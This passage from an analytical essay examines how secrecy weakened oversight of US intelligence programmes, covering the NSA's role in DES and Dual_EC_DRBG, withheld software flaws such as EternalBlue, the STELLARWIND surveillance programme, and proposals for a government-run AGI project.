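The changes to the S-boxes turned out to be an improvement. Around 1990 academics published differential cryptanalysis, a way of analysing codes, and found that DES resisted it remarkably well. IBM's designers had known of the technique since 1974 and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. According to Lipner, IBM's earlier code was much weaker than DES against anyone who knew the technique, despite its longer key. It isn't clear how much credit the NSA deserves, since IBM's designers understood the danger themselves and the Senate committee wrote only that the agency had "indirectly assisted".

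Richard George, who had served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, defended its work in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He said that DES had to be "as good as advertised" because the government and American banks were going to rely on it, and that the evaluators had not expected it to stay in use for so long. The NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which it would hardly have done if it thought the code was useless. But a key that only a rich government could hope to search for would also have suited an agency that reads foreign messages, so the evidence fits both explanations.

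The NSA had a good reason to hide the design criteria for DES, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against other people's codes. But for more than a decade nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had strengthened DES or added a trapdoor (a hidden weakness that only its maker can use). The National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, agreed to let the NSA help review grant proposals in cryptography because it knew of no other competent group in the government.

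NIST used a better method to choose the replacement for DES, a public competition that it opened in 1997. Cryptographers around the world submitted designs and tried to break each other's. The winner, a Belgian design, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The US government uses it even for classified data, so the open process evidently produced a cipher strong enough for secret work.

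### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software makes its keys with a random-number generator. If an eavesdropper can predict the generator's output, the strength of the code makes little difference. In 2006 NIST published a standard that offered four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which the NSA also supplied. If someone picks the constants at random, nobody should be able to predict the output. But whoever picks them can instead choose a pair that comes with a secret number, and use that number to predict the output.

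NIST had repeated warnings about the generator, according to the experts' reports for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. It had taken the generator from an industry standards committee on which the NSA also sat. In October 2004 NIST staff asked where the constants came from and heard that the NSA had said not to discuss it. By 2005 members of the standards committee knew that a trapdoor was possible. The next year researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding some of the output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA said no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

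NIST let users generate their own constants, but any product that needed government certification still had to include the NSA's. The NSA argued that the Defense Department was already using Dual_EC and that existing devices should qualify. Nobody on NIST's staff specialised in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the generator, and the staff spent their limited time on the designs they understood better. They did not believe there was a trapdoor, but later told the experts that NIST should have asked whether to standardise something that could contain one.

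In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the problem in a short talk at a leading cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of building a trapdoor. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the problem in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and had no plans to withdraw the generator. The lack of evidence was weak reassurance, because anyone who had the numbers would have kept them hidden.

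Better evidence came in September 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. His leaks were mostly about surveillance, but these documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it withdrew its support in April 2014. Experts had long distrusted the generator, so it was not in wide use, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). Even so, more than 50 certified encryption products, in software or hardware, included it, and some versions of a library sold by the security company RSA used it by default.

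The experts disagreed about how much the evidence proved. Rivest, the co-inventor of RSA encryption, thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a back door for the NSA, and Felten thought this highly likely. Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened it. Preneel called NIST negligent but couldn't tell whether it had been complicit, because he had not seen the original documents. The NSA has never admitted to a back door. Michael Wertheimer, then its director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop Dual_EC after outsiders discovered the risk was "regrettable".

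Even if a trapdoor like this one is meant only for the NSA, other people can get in by stealing the secret number or replacing the constants with their own. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company, found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Outside researchers worked out that somebody had replaced one of the constants, which would have let the intruder read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

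### NIST's dependence on the NSA

American law requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, about security standards. NIST says the purpose is to coordinate and to avoid conflicting standards. Consultation has often helped. For example, the NSA found and corrected a flaw in its own first design for another standard. But NIST could not tell when the advice was bad. Rivest said NIST had "just a handful" of cryptographers and suggested that it aim for about 40.

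NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it if necessary. In 2006, NIST had the legal authority to refuse the NSA but lacked the staff to do so with confidence. The committee wanted more in-house experts, better records and more open competitions. Its own inquiry also depended on the NSA, which had to review its correspondence with NIST before NIST could release it, and which sent nobody to the experts' main meeting.

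### Undisclosed software flaws

When the NSA discovers a flaw in a computer program, it sometimes tells the manufacturer, who then fixes it for everybody, and sometimes keeps the flaw secret and uses it to break into computers. The NSA's *Infographic* (2015) reported that the agency had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. Manufacturers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency had kept the rest secret for reasons of national security. The agency argued that disclosing a flaw can mean losing intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack, or losing the chance to find worse flaws that others are already exploiting.

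The percentage does not show how many flaws the NSA kept or how important they were. The undisclosed 9 per cent could be one flaw or a thousand, as Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* points out, and the flaws most worth keeping are likely to be those that would do the most harm if others used them. Current and former officials told The Japan Times (2015) that the NSA often used a flaw for its own attacks before reporting it. If so, a flaw could count as disclosed even if Americans had gone unprotected against it for years.

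In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. Some of them exploited flaws in security equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey concluded from interviews and the government's stated policy that the agency "almost certainly should have disclosed" those flaws. On 14 April 2017 the group released tools for Microsoft Windows, including one called EternalBlue. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before the leak.

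On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began to spread between computers through the same flaw, locking their files and demanding payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Health officials estimated that hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Rough estimates of the worldwide damage run as high as $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, used the flaw along with other methods, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

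The NSA was not the only one at fault. Microsoft's fix had been available for two months, and the British health trusts could have protected themselves by installing it or by securing their networks better. With five years' notice instead of two months, many more owners, though not all, would have updated or replaced their machines. Former NSA employees told *The Washington Post*, however, that EternalBlue had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. Outsiders can't see what the agency learned, so they can't really weigh it against the number of cancelled appointments.

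A stock of secret flaws may be vulnerable to theft even if outsiders are unlikely to discover the flaws themselves. The usual argument for keeping a flaw secret is that nobody else is likely to find it, and there is some evidence for this. In a 2017 study of about 200 secret flaws, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discover and publish only around 6 per cent of such a stock each year. But whoever took EternalBlue did not have to find the flaw, because the NSA had already found it and built a working tool.

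### Deciding which flaws to disclose

The NSA once decided internally whether to disclose software flaws. By 2015, the National Security Council oversaw a wider procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015). The public knew little about how the process worked, and in 2014 the digital-rights group EFF sued to see the rules. On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a 14-page charter for the process. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release partly to criticism that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld.

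Under the charter, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from across the government. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and what the government would gain by keeping it secret. If they cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal. They also reconsider the flaws they keep secret. The board includes departments with no interest in spying, such as Commerce, but the NSA runs its secretariat. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), an official defending the process said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" to protect the public.

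The process is better than leaving the choice to the agency that wants to use the flaw, but it has loopholes. Agencies can keep some flaws out of the review, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner or a supplier forbids disclosure. Congress's intelligence committees receive a yearly count of these exclusions, but it is classified, as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, 10 of which it had first considered in earlier years. The government did not know how many of the 39 the manufacturers had fixed. It did not publish how many flaws it had kept, so outsiders cannot update the NSA's figure of 91 per cent.

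## Surveillance after 2001 and the overseers kept out

On 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance inside the United States without court orders. The President's Surveillance Program, code-named STELLARWIND, lasted until January 2007. The country already had a special court, two congressional intelligence committees and several inspectors general to guard against abuse of such power. The White House decided who among them could know about the programme, often one person at a time.

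Much of the evidence comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008. The inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) held about 200 interviews and finished their report in July 2009. Some of the central figures declined to be interviewed or did not answer the inspectors' requests. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2015) explained that the full text was secret and the public had received only a short summary. It released a partly declassified version that year, after The New York Times had sued for it. The office's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) restored a few more passages.

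### What the NSA collected

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The NSA's STELLARWIND programme bypassed the court. The agency intercepted the content of international phone calls and emails when it believed that a participant belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected metadata in bulk, meaning records of who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts started with a suspect's number, looked up its contacts, and then looked up their contacts. The NSA estimated in 2006 that its analysts would see only about one in four million of the telephone records in its database. But the method required the agency to hold the records of a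 great many people whom nobody suspected.

Bush's order relied on his constitutional powers as commander in chief and on the resolution Congress passed that September authorising military force against those responsible for the attacks. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, drafted the order. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, advised him on the technical side, and by Hayden's account nobody else from the NSA or the Justice Department took part. The order let the NSA intercept calls between two people inside the United States, which Hayden discovered only when Addington brought it up weeks later. Hayden said that the agency would not intercept such calls.

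Bush renewed the programme every month or two, signing 43 authorisations. Steven Bradbury, a senior Justice Department lawyer, said the main reason for such frequent renewals was to check that the programme was still useful. Yet in the memorandum for each renewal, intelligence officials described the terrorist threat but did not routinely say whether the programme was helping to meet it. The White House had supplied the closing paragraph, which recommended renewal. If a draft did not make a compelling case, the CIA's acting general counsel sometimes asked the analysts for more information about threats.

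### One lawyer at the Justice Department

John Ashcroft, the attorney general, certified that the programme was lawful on the day he learned of it. The legal analysis came from John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Yoo had written about a hypothetical surveillance programme in September, but his first opinion on the actual programme is dated 2 November, four weeks after it began.

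Until Yoo left in May 2003, only he, Ashcroft and one other Justice Department official had access to the programme. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, never did. Neither did the deputy attorney general, Larry Thompson, although Ashcroft asked the White House to give him access. Yoo acknowledged in his November opinion that it had not gone through the usual editing and review because the subject was so sensitive and time was short.

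Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security, and that courts should read the law as leaving that power alone unless Congress had clearly said otherwise. He did not mention the law's section on war, which allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests Congress had thought about wartime surveillance and set a limit on it.

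Patrick Philbin, who took over from Yoo in 2003, noticed the omission. He and his colleagues later found that Yoo's opinions had also failed to describe accurately what the NSA was collecting. The government blacked out this activity in the released report. An earlier draft of the NSA inspector general's part, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, indicates that the activity was the bulk collection of internet metadata.

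The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". More lawyers might not have stopped the programme in the autumn of 2001, when most of Washington expected another attack, and the lawyers who replaced Yoo eventually approved most of it on different grounds. But Yoo's analysis missed a section of the main statute and described the facts wrongly, which are the sort of mistakes a second reader catches. Within about three months of taking over, Philbin told Ashcroft that the analysis had problems.

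### The NSA's lawyers and inspector general

The NSA's general counsel, Robert Deitz, saw Bush's order on the day it was signed and told Hayden the next day that he thought it was lawful. Deitz also wanted the opinion of the lawyer who handled the agency's interception work, but that lawyer did not yet have access to the programme. Deitz phoned him at home on a secure line and "talked around" the programme without giving details. The lawyer concluded a few days later that it was lawful, and got formal access only afterwards.

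None of the agency's lawyers wrote an opinion. They said that Hayden had not asked for one, that there was no time, and that the attorney general had already certified the programme. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said that one purpose of the attorney general's certificate was to reassure the NSA. The NSA was therefore reassured by a certificate that Ashcroft had signed within hours of hearing about the programme, before Yoo had written an opinion on it.

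The NSA's inspector general knew nothing about STELLARWIND for its first ten months. According to Deitz, the president would not allow him to be told. Hayden thought it would have been wrong to bring him in before operations had settled down, but also recalled having to "make a case" to the White House for including him in August 2002. In December 2003 the inspector general asked Addington for the legal opinions, and was told that the request should come from Hayden.

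Once the inspector general had access, his office carried out three investigations and ten reviews and found no intentional misuse. In 2005 it found that the NSA had kept some people under surveillance after approval ended and had put others under surveillance because of typing errors. A random sample in 2006 gave 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the American phone numbers and email addresses whose content the NSA was monitoring had a link to terrorism. These are good results for an agency working under pressure. However, the office was checking whether the NSA's staff followed the president's order, when the order itself most needed checking.

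### The presiding judge

James Baker, who ran the office that took the government's applications to the surveillance court, was the third Justice Department official with access. He gained it by accident, after he came across "strange, unattributed" language in his work and worked out that there was a programme he did not know about. On 31 January 2002, nearly four months after STELLARWIND began, officials briefed the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, learned of it that May. The court's other judges did not learn of it until January 2006, after newspapers had reported it.

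The programme was an urgent concern for the court because the FBI was receiving leads from it. If an agent used such a lead to apply for a warrant, a judge could approve surveillance based on earlier surveillance that no judge had approved. Lamberth insisted that all applications containing this material come to him. Kollar-Kotelly told the department to remove it, and to warn her if doing so weakened an application. Baker had to ask his lawyers to change their applications without telling them why. He told them that they need not sign anything they were uncomfortable with, and some cases had to go to a different lawyer.

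Kollar-Kotelly also asked how far the president's power to order warrantless surveillance went. The department showed her a letter from Yoo that set out the legal authority in general terms but did not analyse the programme. She could read it at the White House but not keep it. Her requests to bring in more judges failed. She and Lamberth protected the court's own warrants fairly well, but neither had a case in which they could rule on whether STELLARWIND was legal.

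The court gained real power over the surveillance only as the government placed it under court orders, starting with internet metadata in July 2004, followed by telephone records in May 2006 and the content of communications in January 2007. Some judges used that power. In April 2007 Judge Roger Vinson refused to let NSA officials decide for themselves which foreign phone numbers and addresses met the legal standard, though another judge had accepted this arrangement three months earlier. Vinson suggested that the government ask Congress to change the law.

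But the judges had no inspectors and relied on the government to report its own violations. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's incoming telephone records with an "alert list" of numbers, most of which had never met the standard the court set in 2006. The court wrote that it had lost confidence in the government's efforts to comply and barred the NSA from searching the records without permission in each case, except in emergencies. It let the NSA keep collecting them because officials had repeatedly said the records were vital to national security.

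### The Gang of Eight and Senator Rockefeller's letter

At first only half of the Gang of Eight knew about the programme, though its defenders often said that the group knew. On 25 October 2001 Hayden briefed the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The NSA's dated list of briefings does not show all eight leaders together until 10 March 2004, when the programme was in trouble. Hayden and his successor had given 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff by January 2007, only about a third of them before newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005. Hayden said that he answered questions for as long as members had any, and that nobody suggested he should stop.

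Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. On 17 July he wrote to Cheney, hours after a briefing, that the programme raised "profound oversight issues", in words reproduced by Media Matters (2006). He was neither a technician nor a lawyer, he wrote, and the security rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer of his own, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. According to emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), he also told Cheney that it sounded like a data-mining project which the Senate was just then refusing to fund. He wrote the letter by hand. (In 1945 the War Department had rebuked Congressman Engel for dictating his questions about the Manhattan Project to a stenographer.)

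A lawyer on Rockefeller's staff could have read FISA and asked about the 15-day rule for wartime. An engineer could have asked how many innocent people's records the NSA needed for its searches. That summer Philbin was finding that the legal opinions were defective, but Rockefeller had no way to learn this. Neither man could openly ask the other for help.

Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that he had never heard Rockefeller object in nearly three years and called the release "a bit disingenuous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Roberts was "puzzled" by Rockefeller's claim that he could do nothing. There is some doubt about when Rockefeller first knew of the programme. The NSA's list records a briefing for the committee's chairman and vice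 chairman in January 2003, but Rockefeller's staff gave UPI (2005) the impression that he learned of it later.

Roberts had a point, because a senator who believes a secret programme may be illegal can ask more questions, demand another briefing or try to hold up the agency's money. Rockefeller's one letter in two and a half years was not much resistance. But he could not have told most of his committee why he wanted their votes. He said in a statement, reposted by the blog Progress Pond, that the administration had never given the briefed members a chance to approve or disapprove the programme.

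Arlen Specter, a Republican like Bush, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2006. Although his committee is responsible for the surveillance law, he was not among the leaders who had been told about the surveillance programme. In June 2006 he wrote an open letter to Cheney complaining that the administration was disregarding both the courts and Congress. He could complain in public because he had learned of the programme from the newspapers.

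### March 2004

Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003. Philbin had to press the White House for several weeks before it let Goldsmith see the programme his office was supposed to be judging. Goldsmith shared Philbin's doubts about Yoo's opinions. In December the two men told Gonzales and Addington of these doubts and asked them to bring in James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. Goldsmith wrote in his notes that the White House lawyers bristled at this, but they gave way in late January.

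Comey shared the doubts and explained them to Ashcroft over lunch on 4 March. Ashcroft agreed, but three hours later he fell ill and went into hospital, which left Comey in charge of the department. The programme's authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Comey's lawyers told the White House that they could not support part of the collection. At a meeting on 9 March to which Comey was not invited, Cheney said the president might have to renew the programme without the Justice Department. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, replied that he "could have a problem with that".

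At a meeting the next afternoon, Cheney and other officials told the eight congressional leaders about the disagreement. They invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders could not question the people who objected. Gonzales said the leaders' consensus was to continue, but several Democrats who were there disputed this in 2007.

That evening Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to see Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey heard that they were coming and got there first. According to Comey's testimony, Ashcroft told the visitors in strong terms what was wrong with the programme, then said that his view did not matter because Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. The new order clarified what the NSA could collect and applied the clarifications to the past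 as well as the future.

Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller all considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a resignation letter. On 12 March Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately. Comey came away thinking that nobody had fully informed Bush of the legal doubts, although the president's staff had known about them for weeks. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey on a solution, and over the following weeks Bush narrowed the programme. According to the leaked draft, the NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk at the end of March. Kollar-Kotelly let the collection resume in July, under a court order that officials thought gave them everything they needed.

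The White House gave up one kind of collection for less than four months, then resumed it on a firmer legal basis, which it could probably have done two years earlier. None of the official overseers forced the change. Bush acted when a handful of his own appointees, most of whom the White House had been reluctant to inform, seemed ready to leave in an election year, and nobody would deliberately design oversight to depend on that.

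### The case for keeping the circle small

Hayden's main argument was speed. FISA let the government begin emergency surveillance and apply to the court within 72 hours. But the attorney general first had to be satisfied that the case would meet the court's standard, and several sets of lawyers had to review it. Those steps could take too long if a terrorist was changing phones. The NSA could also react to a new number much faster if it already had the records it needed.

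This is a good reason to change the law, and Congress was willing to discuss it. In the days after the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment letting the president conduct foreign intelligence surveillance without a court order. On 20 September the NSA's general counsel wrote to Gonzales to ask whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no record of a reply. Five weeks after the letter, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which made other changes to FISA.

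Defenders can answer that a public debate would have told al-Qaeda what the NSA could intercept, and that even closed hearings leak. Congress did pass such a law publicly in August 2007, the Protect America Act, which let the NSA intercept foreigners' communications inside the United States without individual court orders. Newspapers had already revealed much of the secret by then, so the same debate might still have done harm in 2001, but the Act's passage shows that legislators would not necessarily have refused. The fear of leaks is a much weaker reason for excluding Yoo's supervisor or the NSA's own inspector general, whose jobs already involved handling secrets. The need for haste can justify a few weeks of improvisation more easily than five years.

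### What the programme produced

Cheney credited the programme with keeping the country safe. "It's not an accident that we haven't been hit in four years," he said, according to CBS News. Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers who were living in the United States before the attacks. He also saw value in the lack of suspicious calls, which suggested that the country had fewer hidden terrorist cells than officials had feared.

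The FBI had to follow up the leads, and it tried several times to judge their worth. Its first assessment, in 2004, relied on anecdotes and informal feedback from field offices. In early 2006 it did two statistical studies, which counted a lead as significant if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. In the first, 1.2 per cent of a sample of leads from 2001 to 2005 were significant. In the second, which covered one set of leads from August 2004 to January 2006, none were. Mueller still thought the programme useful and said that he would not judge it by its percentage of hits. That is reasonable up to a point, since one lead that stops a bombing is worth many that go nowhere. But to follow up the leads that went nowhere, agents had to check on people who turned out to have no connection with terrorism, and the FBI usually kept what it had learned about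 them.

The CIA never assessed the programme systematically. Its inspector general found that secrecy had made the intelligence less useful, because too many of the people with access were senior managers and too few were working analysts. Together, the inspectors general could not say how much the programme had contributed. When they asked for examples of success, officials at different agencies kept naming the same few cases. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi, quotes a newspaper summary that described the programme's effectiveness as "unclear".

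The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency with access to secret material, gave a better answer. Congress had made it independent in 2007, but it had no full-time chairman until May 2013, days before Snowden's leaks began. In 2014 it published separate reports on two programmes that had grown out of STELLARWIND.

The first dealt with the bulk collection of American telephone records. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. It also rejected the argument about the September hijackers, because the agencies had failed to share what they already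 knew about them. The board concluded by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it, which Congress did in 2015.

The other report, on the interception of foreigners' messages under section 702 of FISA, was much more favourable. Under section 702, which had replaced the Protect America Act, the NSA chose particular targets, about 89,000 of them in 2013, and collected the content of their messages. The board credited the programme with revealing previously unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty of the cases it examined. It thought the core of the programme lawful but worried about how many Americans' messages the NSA collected incidentally and how freely officials could search them.

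From 2001 to 2013, officials usually defended both kinds of surveillance together, as a single tool that saved lives. People without access could not check that claim. A small group of outsiders with clearances took a few months to find that one kind was quite valuable and the other had little value.

### Waiting for complaints

The board examined these programmes because Snowden had revealed the first of them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, explains why so much oversight begins this way. It argues that scholars who had long accused Congress of neglecting to supervise government agencies were looking for the wrong kind of supervision. They were looking for "police patrols", routine inspections in which legislators or their staff check a sample of an agency's work for problems. The alternative is "fire alarms",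 in which Congress gives citizens and interest groups the right to see what an agency is doing, complain about it and take it to court, and legislators step in when somebody raises the alarm.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, suits legislators. Patrols take up time on matters nobody minds, and they can still miss the worst abuses because they cover only a sample. Complaints direct attention to things voters care about, and the people complaining do most of the monitoring. This may well be the better system for an agency that sets bus fares or inspects meat.

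Oversight through the courts fails when people do not know they have been watched. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the NSA was intercepting their messages. Four months later Snowden leaked a court order that required a telephone company to hand over its customers' records. The American Civil Liberties Union could sue because it was one of those customers, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the bulk collection of phone records illegal.

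The alarm about a secret programme usually has to come from an insider who risks prison. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in Baker's office, noticed that some warrant applications followed an unusual route and that nobody would explain why. He telephoned The New York Times in 2004. The newspaper held the story for about a year after officials argued that publishing it would damage national security. FBI agents searched Tamm's house in 2007, but the government eventually decided not to prosecute him.

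Secret programmes therefore depend on patrols, the kind of oversight that legislators have least reason to do. Members who do this work well can't tell anyone about it, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist who has studied the intelligence committees, argues that it wins few votes and takes years to learn.

### The rules for telling Congress

Under American law, a president must approve each covert action (a secret attempt to influence events abroad) in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, but may limit the report to the Gang of Eight in extraordinary circumstances. The law makes no such exception for intelligence collection, although agencies may take account of the need to protect sources and methods. The Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that STELLARWIND looked like collection, and that briefing only a few leaders appeared inconsistent with the law.

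Congress tightened the rules on covert action in 2010. A president who tells only the Gang of Eight must now explain why in writing and give the other committee members a general description of what has been approved, so they at least know there is something to ask about. The arrangement for the Pentagon's most sensitive special access programmes, known as "waived" programmes, is no better than the one Rockefeller had. The few senior members of the defence committees who get the details must judge a weapon or a computer system with very little expert help.

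Even a well-staffed committee can depend on the agency it oversees. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA gave the committee's staff millions of pages of documents, but made them read the documents in a building it controlled, on computers it supplied. Among the files, the staff found an internal CIA review that supported many of their criticisms. The CIA suspected that they had obtained it improperly, and in January 2014 it searched the part of the network reserved for the committee. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff.

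Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, made the search public that March. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had gained improper access and that the request for charges was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein. A panel he had appointed later recommended no punishment, arguing that the CIA had a duty to protect its secrets and that there had been no clear agreement about who could look at what. The CIA did not stop the investigation, and the committee published a long summary of its findings in December 2014. But the episode would probably have stayed secret if Feinstein had been less stubborn or the inspector general more anxious to please his director.

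### Inspectors general and the Privacy Board since 2025

Inspectors general are well placed to oversee a secret agency, but they can only recommend changes. The heads of some departments, including the secretary of defence, may also stop an inquiry to protect national security, provided they tell Congress. When STELLARWIND began, the agency's director appointed the NSA's inspector general. Since a 2014 change in the law, the president has made the appointment with the Senate's approval, which makes the inspector general more independent of the director but not of the White House.

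In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had been the first NSA inspector general under the new rules. A few days later Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy Board, among them Edward Felten, the computer scientist who had reviewed NIST's dealings with the NSA. That left the board with one of its five members, too few to open a new investigation or issue a formal report. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that two of the removals from the board were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

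The administration argued that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including the people who inspect it. It is fair to ask how voters can hold a president responsible for what the agencies do if he can't choose his own officials, but voters learned of STELLARWIND only after they had re-elected Bush. A 2022 law meant to protect inspectors general requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In September 2025 another federal judge found that Trump had broken this law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors because he could have sent the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

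## Proposals for a single state-run AGI project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members voted for. Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security.

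The proposal was milder than its name suggested, since it would not replace the competing developers with a single national project. The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defence to give the industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which would require manufacturers to fill these orders before others. But the government might end up directing the work if it paid for much of it and had priority access to the chips. The commissioners did not specify in their recommendation who would run the programme, who could halt it or how much Congress would learn about it.

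The AGI the commissioners proposed would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025, neither Congress nor the new Trump administration wanted to regulate AI much.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Five months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that Washington would take charge of AGI whether or not people thought it should. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought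 frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a system breaking into critical computer networks by itself, would change the mood much as Covid did in March 2020, when American officials went from playing down the virus to shutting the country within weeks.

Aschenbrenner mainly predicted a state-run AGI project, but he also thought the alternatives were worse. Much of his case was about security. He argued that private companies had almost no chance of keeping out Chinese intelligence once stealing model weights became its top priority, and that only the government could vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them constantly and defend the data centres against physical attack. He considered security almost enough reason on its own, because a company's careful safety work would achieve little if a less careful state had already copied its model.

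He also argued that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that democracies already know how to control weapons. The US military could seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it, and nobody thinks the country would be safer if private companies kept their own nuclear arsenals as a check on the government's. The AI companies' special governance arrangements, by contrast, had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

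Aschenbrenner thought a single project could give up some of its lead for safety. If tests of a new model gave ambiguous results, the project's managers could delay the next training run by three months, whereas competing companies would have to agree on the delay. He doubted that ordinary regulation could cope when the situation changed every week.

The argument about weapons is the most appealing of these, but it relies partly on soldiers who can refuse orders. If AI systems replace the soldiers, somebody must decide in advance which orders the systems will refuse. Aschenbrenner saw some of the dangers. He noted that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, advised against repeating that secrecy, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. He wasn't confident that the government would run the project competently.

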